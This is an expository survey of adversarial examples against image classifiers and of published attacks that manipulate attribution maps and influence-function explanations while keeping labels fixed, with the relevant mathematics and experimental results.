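# Adversarial examples and attacks on explanations: why small input changes can alter a model's label, its explanation, or both

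## Background: adversarial examples and maps of important pixels

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give a wrong label. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly as a clue to what such networks learn. An attribution map, which comes from research on explaining predictions, gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its importance to the prediction. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the picture. In 2017, researchers connected the two subjects by finding small input changes that alter the map but not the label. Adversarial examples and attribution maps both depend on the derivative of a network's output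 with respect to its input.

### Classifiers, scores and perturbations

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score $S_c(x)$, or logit, for every class $c$ and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the correct label $y$ has a low probability.

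A perturbation $\delta$ is the change that an attacker adds to the input, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is its largest allowed size. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$. Some work limits the Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) instead. Both norms only approximate what people notice. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, include human judgement in the definition by assuming a ground-truth classifier that represents it. They call $x'$ an adversarial example to $x$ if the two are close, the ground-truth classifier puts them in the same meaningful class, and the trained classifier is right about $x$ but wrong about $x'$. A change that makes a 3 look like an 8 to people therefore does not produce an adversarial example.

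### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = l, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $f$ is the classifier. The exact problem is hard for a neural network. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $l$ instead, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest perturbation that still worked. The method succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet photo-recognition contest had started the boom in deep learning. It labelled a whole column of assorted perturbed photographs "ostrich", at an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

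Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

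Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one network fool another. They split the MNIST training set into two halves, then trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and a third network on the second. Perturbations made for the first network fooled the second on 26.2% of digits and the third on 5.9%, while noise of the same size caused error rates of about 2.5%. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. So the smallest perturbation that works on one network mostly fails on another, but a somewhat larger step in the same direction often succeeds, even when the two networks have no training examples in common.

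"Intriguing properties of neural networks" offered a tentative explanation that proved short-lived: adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space that are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals.

### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that no pockets are necessary, and no complicated non-linear behaviour either. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$. A perturbation changes it by $w \cdot \delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, the best choice for the attacker moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the score then moves by

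$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ the number of input values. The budget $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $n$. The effect on the score does.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, or about 0.0039, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. Changing one value shifts the score by about 0.00004, but changing every value in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 0.0039 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of this class against any other rise by a factor of $e^{5.9}$, or roughly 365. Random noise is much less harmful because its contributions mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, changes with random signs typically shift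 the score by 0.0039 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

The weight of 0.01 is an assumption, and the shift grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight stays the same as pictures get larger. Networks usually start training with weights that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, in which case the shift grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Even then, for random Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, the same invisible step moves the score by about 1.2, which is more than the score's standard deviation of at most 1.

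Designers keep deep networks close to linear because nearly linear functions are easier to train. The most common building block, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space is divided into regions and the score follows one linear formula within each. Petersen and Zech extend the argument to such networks. For a two-class network with output $\Phi$, whose sign is the label, a step along the gradient only slightly longer than $|\Phi(x)| / \|\nabla \Phi(x)\|$ flips the label, provided that both the linear region and the true class extend that far. A confident network is therefore still vulnerable if its gradient is large.

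Bounding the same ratio would rule out attacks within a certain distance. If the output can change by at most $C$ times the distance moved (a Lipschitz bound), and the input is correctly classified with an output of size $s$, no adversarial example lies closer than $s/C$. For real networks, the provable $C$ tends to be too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and their product is close to 800,000.

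### Attacks by gradient, and training against them

The linear view led directly to a fast attack. Over a short distance the loss is close to its tangent, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, so the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weight vector:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

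This is the fast gradient sign method, or the sign attack. It needs only one gradient, which takes little compute to calculate with backpropagation, the routine used in training. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a maxout network (a piecewise linear relative of ReLU networks) misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is clearly visible, but they argue that this is acceptable because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink and people still read the digits without difficulty.

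They also used linearity to explain why perturbations made for one network also fool others. If different networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier, changing the input in a direction that misleads one will mislead the others. To test this, they gave a plain linear classifier adversarial digits made for the maxout network. When both were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is non-linear. These results support their claim, which is only that linearity is a large part of the explanation.

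There is an awkward fact for the linear account, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, press against it: attacks that take many small steps beat the one-step attack. On a truly linear function the first step would already be the best one. The iterated attack is projected gradient descent, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

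$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than the budget, and $\Pi$ moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can adjust when the gradient changes direction. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. This led them to conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better.

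Adversarial training is the corresponding defence: it trains a network on adversarial examples of itself, labelled correctly. As a formula,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For a linear two-class model with labels $y = \pm 1$, the inner problem has an exact solution, and the loss becomes $\log\big(1 + \exp(\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b))\big)$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $b$ is a constant. The worst perturbation can flip a correct label unless the model is right by a margin of more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For deep networks, researchers approximate the maximum with an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean examples and sign-attack examples, which reduced the error on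 such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner problem and reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training remains the dominant defence. It also changes attribution maps, which complicates any comparison between the robustness of labels and that of explanations.

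### Where the theory stands

Salvatore and colleagues review the explanations for why adversarial examples exist and find no consensus. Besides linearity, the candidates include decision boundaries that tilt too close to the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) questions whether such features are the full explanation, since a perturbation need not add or remove any. Salvatore and colleagues propose another explanation, that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class is far too large. For a standard ImageNet network, this set extends over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural pictures of the class, so any photograph lies close to the set of any other class. Across 18 CIFAR-10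 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but this correlation does not establish which causes the other.

The firmest theoretical results are for untrained networks with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in such convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, a single gradient step flips a two-class label with probability at least 0.95. If most input values are not close to zero, the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$, which for the photograph above is about 1/388 of the picture's length, times a constant. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, a large enough input, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*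 (Daniely, 2025) had already covered ReLU, but did not give a way to find the perturbation. The 2026 proof also bears directly on explanations, because it shows that the label can flip while the gradient's direction hardly changes. Over the whole distance needed to flip the label, the gradient changes by at most a third of its length, and by less as the input grows.

### Attribution maps

The simplest attribution map is the gradient map, also called a saliency map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) motivates it with the same linear score as the attack. If $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, so one takes the slope of the score at the picture in question:

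$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A displayed gradient map usually shows absolute values, with each pixel's three colour channels merged into one number. The sign attack uses a closely related gradient, which for the usual cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradient maps of all classes. The attack keeps only the signs of this sum, while people reading a map for an explanation look mostly at the sizes.

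A slope measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Take a score with a single input, $S(x) = \min(x, 1)$, at $x = 2$. The slope there is zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 lifted the score from 0 to 1. Gradient times input,

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

multiplies each slope by the value present. For a linear score without a constant term it splits the score exactly among the pixels, but in the example it is still zero.

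Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, repair this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, which gives 2 × ½ = 1, the correct amount. In general, the values add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. A perturbation that leaves the score unchanged therefore can't change the sum of the map, only move importance between pixels. The method also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Several proofs use sets of such axioms to single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature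 Attribution* (2026) cautions that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and with a black one, a black pixel always gets zero, however much the network relies on it.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, one for each filter, which record where in the picture the filter responds. Grad-CAM averages the score's slope over each grid of $Z$ cells, uses the average as that grid's weight, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

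$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \text{map}_{uv} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the coarse result to the size of the picture. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. The rules for doing this depend on how the network is built, so DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes.

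ReLU networks pose a technical problem for anyone who wants to attack a gradient map. To push the map in some direction, an attacker has to know how the gradient responds to the input, which takes second derivatives. Inside a linear region the gradient is constant, so these are all zero. The map does change from region to region, but in jumps that a derivative does not register. The usual way out is to replace ReLU, while computing the perturbation, by a smooth substitute called softplus:

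$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus rounds off the corner of ReLU at zero. The two functions never differ by more than $(\log 2)/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ barely changes the network's scores. Softplus has a second derivative everywhere, which peaks at $\beta/4$ at zero, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the bend gentler.

### Two senses of transfer

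The word "transfer" has two meanings in this literature. Researchers transferred an idea from attacks on labels to attacks on explanations when they kept the search for a worst-case perturbation but replaced the loss with a measure of how far the attribution map has moved. A perturbation transfers when it was made against one network and also works on another, as with the MNIST digits of 2013, or when it was made against one explanation method and also distorts the map from another. "Transferability" refers only to this second meaning. It has to be measured separately for labels and maps, because two networks can agree on nearly every label and still have quite different gradients, so a perturbation that changes the label on both may not distort the map on both.

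## How the attack on labels was turned on explanations

An attack on a label and an attack on an explanation solve nearly the same problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack on labels as a search through the allowed perturbations for the one that maximises the loss. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, search the same set for the perturbation that changes the attribution map most, and add a condition on the label:

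$$\text{attack on the label:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$$\text{attack on the map:} \quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(R(x), R(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the attribution map for picture $x$, $D$ measures how far apart two maps are, and $f$ gives the label. The condition keeps the label fixed because, if it changed, the new map would explain the score of a different class, and a difference between the maps would be unsurprising.

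Someone attacking a label can reuse the training loss. Maps have no ready-made equivalent, so someone attacking an explanation has to decide what counts as a large change. There is also no correct map equivalent to the correct label $y$, so the attack compares the new map with the old one, regardless of how good the old one was. A successful attack therefore shows that two almost identical pictures with the same label get different maps, but not which map is wrong.

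Ghorbani and colleagues were concerned about people who act on explanations. Suppose a classifier labels a pathology image malignant and the map highlights one section of the tissue. A doctor might investigate that section, base treatment on it, or look for similar features in other patients. If an indistinguishable image, also labelled malignant, highlights another section, the doctor may be misled even though the classifier was right both times. Their other example is a lender who wants to know why an algorithm rated someone a credit risk. They also warn that an attacker could draw attention away from the relevant features, and that the unchanged label would make this hard to notice. These scenarios motivated the work, but the experiments used ordinary photographs and involved no doctors or lenders.

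Baniecki and Biecek's (2023) survey of more than 50 papers, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods.

### The algorithm

Ghorbani and colleagues based their attack directly on the iterated sign attack that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Kurakin and colleagues measured brightness on the 0–255 scale of image files and moved every value by one level per step. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the signed steps, the clipping to the budget and the 0–255 scale, on which a budget of 8 is about 3% of the brightness range.

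| | Attack on the label | Attack on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to increase | loss for the correct label | difference between the maps |
| Size of a step | 1 level | half a level |
| Number of steps at ε = 8 | 10 | 300 |
| Picture the attacker keeps | the last one | the one with the largest difference among those that keep the label |
| Derivatives needed for a gradient map | first | second |

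Three hundred half-level steps could move a value by 150 levels, many times the limit, so most of the attack rearranges the perturbation within that limit. The number of steps was a fixed setting, so it doesn't measure how much harder maps are to change than labels.

The algorithm chooses each step to change the explanation map, without regard to the label, and at the end discards every picture whose label has changed. This can only work if many perturbations change the map a lot without changing the label.

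Before comparing maps, Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values and divide each map by its sum. A map that becomes twice as strong everywhere then counts as unchanged, because the relative importance of the pixels is the same. They define the difference in three ways:

$$D_{\text{top-}k} = -\sum_{i \in B} R_i(x+\delta), \qquad D_{\text{centre}} = \big\|C(x+\delta) - C(x)\big\|_2, \qquad D_{\text{region}} = \sum_{i \in A} R_i(x+\delta).$$

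In the top-$k$ attack, $B$ is the set of the $k$ most important pixels in the original map, and the attack reduces their importance. In the centre attack, $C$ is the map's centre of mass, the average position of the pixels weighted by importance. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it because it often captures the user's attention. The region attack concentrates importance in an area $A$ that the attacker picks. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* first appeared in October 2017, and its November 2018 revision added the region attack.

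A made-up row of four pixels illustrates the differences. Suppose the map changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3). The two pixels that were most important now hold 0.4 of the importance instead of 0.8. The centre of mass moves from position 1.8 to position 2.7. If the attacker's region is the last pixel, its share triples. The objectives do not always rise together. If importance moves from the middle of a picture equally to its left and right edges, the top-$k$ objective rises steeply, but the centre of mass stays where it was.

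For each step, the attacker needs the derivative of $D$ with respect to the picture, which for a gradient map $G$ contains the second derivatives of the score:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial D}{\partial G_i}\, \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

The attack needs second derivatives, which are zero with ReLU, so it would never leave its starting point. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus while they compute the perturbation, then give the perturbed image to the original ReLU network. They are attacking a slightly different network, but the result carries over to the original.

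A photograph with 150,528 values has almost 23 billion second derivatives, but the formula needs only their product with one vector, which software can compute in roughly the time of a few ordinary gradients.

### How far the maps moved

For the main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues drew 512 correctly classified images at random from the ImageNet test set. The classifier was SqueezeNet, a compact pre-trained network. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and compared the attacks with random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by the full $\varepsilon$.

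The noise alone changed the maps a lot. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the original and noisy pictures shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels, for all three explanation methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, and changed the maps significantly even at $\varepsilon = 2$. In the paper's illustrated examples, the network was more confident in its label after the attack than before.

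The result for noise does differ from what researchers knew about labels, which random noise rarely changes, but part of the contrast comes from the measure. A label changes only when another class wins, whereas a pixel can drop out of the top 1,000 after a slight loss of rank. Those 1,000 pixels are about 2% of a picture of some 50,000, so two unrelated maps would share only about 20 of them, and an overlap approaching 300 is far above chance. Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise disturbed small patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. Their figures support a warning against reading much into single pixels or small groups of them. Researchers still argue about which similarity measure to use.

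The top-$k$ and centre attacks did about equally well on the overlap and on the rank correlation, which compares the full ordering of the pixels. The centre attack was better at moving the centre of mass. This mattered to Ghorbani and colleagues because, of their measures, the shift of the centre best matched how different two maps looked to them, though they ran no study with other viewers.

Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack and the least sensitive to noise. They average slopes from the whole path (100 in this experiment), so a change of slope near the picture affects only part of the result. Still, their top-1,000 overlap also fell below 30% under noise.

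Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network that reached 73% accuracy, and the ranking of methods was the same. The smaller CIFAR-10 pictures were more robust than the ImageNet ones. They take this as support for the view that fragility grows with the number of inputs, but the two experiments also used different networks, so picture size is not the only possible cause.

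### Changing the training examples behind a prediction

An explanation can also name training examples instead of pixels. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to answer the question of how the loss on a test picture would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Write $z = (x, y)$ for the test picture with its label and $z_i$ for a training example. The influence of $z_i$ is

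$$I(z_i, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i).$$

The factor on the right is the training example's pull on the network's parameters. The matrix $H_\theta$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples resist that pull. (The matrix that describes curvature is a different one, which contains derivatives with respect to pixels.) The factor on the left converts the resulting parameter shift into a change in the loss on the test picture. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a linear digit classifier by removing influential training examples one at a time and retraining. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual ones.

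Koh and Liang had already used influence functions to find invisible changes to training images that flip the label of a test image. Ghorbani and colleagues changed only the test image, so that it keeps its label but other training examples appear to be responsible for it. Both attacks differentiate the influence with respect to pixels, but Koh and Liang use the pixels of the training image, while Ghorbani and colleagues use those of the test image.

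For influence functions one step was enough:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{3} I(z_{(i)}, z)\Big),$$

where $z_{(1)}$ to $z_{(3)}$ are the three training images with the most influence on the original. The formula is simple because only the left-hand factor of the influence depends on the test picture. It also avoids the trouble with ReLU. The derivative it needs is taken once by a parameter and once by a pixel, and this does not vanish in a piecewise linear network. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, for instance, differentiating by $w_i$ and then by $x_i$ gives 1. So even a linear classifier, whose gradient map is the same for every picture, can have influence rankings that change with the picture.

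To test the attack, Ghorbani and colleagues retrained only the last layer of Inception v3, a pre-trained image network, on 1,000 photographs to tell roses from sunflowers. Its validation accuracy was 97.5%. They then perturbed 200 test images. At $\varepsilon = 8$, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise had much less effect here than it had on maps. At a budget of about 10, it reduced the rank correlation to 0.8 and generally left the top images in place. In one example, the training images given as the explanation for a sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, while the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased.

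These numbers come from a two-class problem in which only the last layer was trained, and the influence formula counts only that layer's parameters. They do not measure how stable influence rankings are for a network trained end to end.

Later attacks on influence functions returned to the training data, whose owners may have a financial motive. If a developer pays the owners of the most influential training data, an owner has a reason to make their data look more influential. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, used ordinary adversarial examples for this purpose. Unusual training points tend to receive high influence, so the dishonest owner perturbs real data until the developer's current model gets it wrong, then submits it for the next round of training. This raised the owner's share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of what it would have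 been. The attack needs only the model's predictions, and it uses an unchanged method for attacking labels to attack explanations. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, also found systematic ways to manipulate influence scores, for logistic regression on image features and on standard tabular datasets from fairness research.

### Choosing the new map

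The top-$k$ and centre attacks push a map away from what it was, and the result is often a meaningless scatter that might make a user suspicious. Attacks on labels had long had a stronger form, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, did the same for explanations. Their attacker picks an entire target map $R^{\text{target}}$ and looks for a picture $x'$ that minimises

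$$\big\|R(x') - R^{\text{target}}\big\|^2 + \gamma\, \big\|p(x') - p(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term draws the map towards the target. The second keeps the outputs where they were, and the number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

The 2017 attack by Ghorbani and colleagues strictly limits how much the pixels can change, but requires only that the winning class stays on top. Dombrowski and colleagues keep all of the network's outputs nearly constant, so someone monitoring its confidence wouldn't notice the attack either. However, their formula doesn't limit the change to the pixels. They run gradient descent on the picture, keep it within the valid brightness range, and measure afterwards how similar it still is to the original.

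They too replace ReLU with softplus during the search and test the result on the original network. They also increase $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, which shrinks the largest gap between the two functions from about 0.07 to 0.007. This helped slightly but was not essential. For one network, DenseNet-121, they had to start at 30, because with smaller values the softplus network's map did not resemble the map they wanted to manipulate.

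The main experiment covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a widely used ImageNet network. Three were gradient maps, gradient times input, and integrated gradients. The others change the rules by which information travels back through the network:

- Guided backpropagation sets negative parts of the gradient to zero on the way back through each ReLU.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the winning class and divides its relevance among the units of each earlier layer, in proportion to their contributions.
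- Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before it propagates anything back.

For each method, they ran the attack on 100 randomly selected images. The target was the map that the same method produced for another random photograph. The search took 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods. In one example, a picture of a dog ends up with the map of a cat. For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, every picture kept its label, and the median change in the output vector was on the order of 0.001. Results for gradient maps were comparable on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and the attack also worked on CIFAR-10.

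Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can produce any explanation map they choose. Their best-known example supports this, with a map that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". The systematic evidence is narrower, because the 100 runs only used target maps that the same method had produced for real photographs. This hardly limits an attacker, since a natural-looking map is the most useful one to plant. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the effect to the curvature of the network and propose smoothing the explanation as a remedy.

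### Later attacks with fewer requirements

Both of these attacks on maps require the network's weights. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the predictions and maps that a system returns. It takes the class with the second-highest predicted probability, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog, and finds the picture that the network labels as a cat with the highest confidence. It then blends the values that matter most in the cat's map into the dog picture at a strength of 3% to 15%, without any search or gradient. On ImageNet, with one convolutional network and one transformer, this changed gradient maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT more than Gaussian noise of matching strength did, and the effect was larger on the transformer. The method is cruder than the gradient attacks. Pesce and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation becomes quite visible at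 the upper end of their settings, and a comparison with noise cannot show how much less effective the attack is than one that uses gradients.

Signed steps are still used, now against models that connect pictures with text. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack CLIP, which labels a picture by finding the text that matches it best. The explanation is a coarse grid that shows how well each patch of the picture matches a given text. Their objective rewards a match with the wrong text in some patches and penalises any change to the prediction. CLIP computes the grid without taking derivatives, so the attack needs only first derivatives.

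In the reported averages, no predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. The maps changed less than the paper's conclusions suggest. On ImageNet, between 45% and 55% of the patches that were in the top set before or after the attack were in it both times. If the set was the same size both times, roughly two thirds of the original top patches stayed in it. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, more than four fifths did.

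### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) raised the same concern in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, which does not cite Ghorbani and colleagues. They started with the requirement that similar inputs should get similar explanations, rather than with an attacker. They gave two reasons for this requirement. An explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and people who use an explanation to predict what the model will do with slightly different inputs need it to hold for those inputs too.

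They measure violations by the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

$$\Lambda(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

This ratio is a local version of the Lipschitz bound, applied to the explanation instead of the network's output. Ghorbani and colleagues ask how much a map can change when the input change is limited to a fixed size, whereas the ratio can also be large when a much smaller input change causes a moderate change in the map. The formula places no condition on the label, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have in mind input changes too small to affect the prediction much.

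Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted to compare explanation methods of every kind, including two that treat the model as a black box. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution with a formula from game theory for dividing a reward among players. Since most of the methods have no usable gradient from end to end, they searched for the worst nearby input with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. They allowed 200 trials per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. A search this short can easily miss the maximum, so the values are better read as lower bounds.

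On a made-up problem with two input features, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but inconsistent ones for a small neural network. On MNIST digits, small perturbations significantly affected the explanations from every method, and LIME's most of all. LIME assigns importance to whole patches of the picture, so a patch that enters or leaves the explanation changes many pixels at once. Overall, the black-box methods were less stable than those that use gradients, even though the search for perturbations that would change their explanations was shorter. The search took too much computation to repeat often on full-size photographs, so the evidence there is limited to a few images. For one, a network gave a picture of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and its perturbed copy 0.7307, yet the gradient maps were remarkably different.

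One of their tests used no perturbations because its dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by categories, which can't be changed by a small amount. Instead, they compared about 600 real cases from the test set with their neighbours and looked for the pair whose explanations differed most relative to the distance between the two cases. Such instability could affect two people with similar records who each ask for the reasons behind a decision.

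Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also raise an objection to their own requirement. They ask whether an explanation should include noisy background pixels if the classifier relies partly on them, but unevenly from one picture to the next. They answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants to know exactly what influenced the output, including the unstable parts. If the goal is instead to learn about the thing being modelled, the explanation should show the aspects that the model uses consistently, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think it may then have to be more robust than the model itself.

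## Why a small change to the input can turn the gradient

An attack on a label has to move a score. An attack on a gradient map has to move the gradient of that score. For a small perturbation $\delta$, calculus estimates both movements:

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S / \partial x_i \partial x_j$. The label changes when another class's score exceeds that of the current label, which depends on $\nabla S \cdot \delta$ for the two classes and on the initial gap between their scores. The change in the map depends on $H\delta$, whose entry $i$ adds up, over all pixels $j$, how much the change to pixel $j$ alters the slope at pixel $i$.

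The gradient of the score $S$ at a point does not determine the Hessian $H$ there, so a steep score can have no curvature and an almost flat one can curve sharply. A small perturbation $\delta$ perpendicular to the gradient has $\nabla S \cdot \delta = 0$, so it leaves the score unchanged to first order. A photograph with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions of this kind. If $H\delta$ is not zero in one of them, the gradient changes but the score hardly does.

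### One hidden unit is not enough

A linear score $w \cdot x$ has the gradient $w$ everywhere, so no perturbation can change its map. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore begin their analysis with the simplest non-linear case, a single unit $S = g(w \cdot x)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla S = g'(w \cdot x)\, w, \qquad H = g''(w \cdot x)\, w w^\top,$$

and the importance of pixel $i$ changes, relative to its old value, by

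$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w \cdot \delta)\, \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

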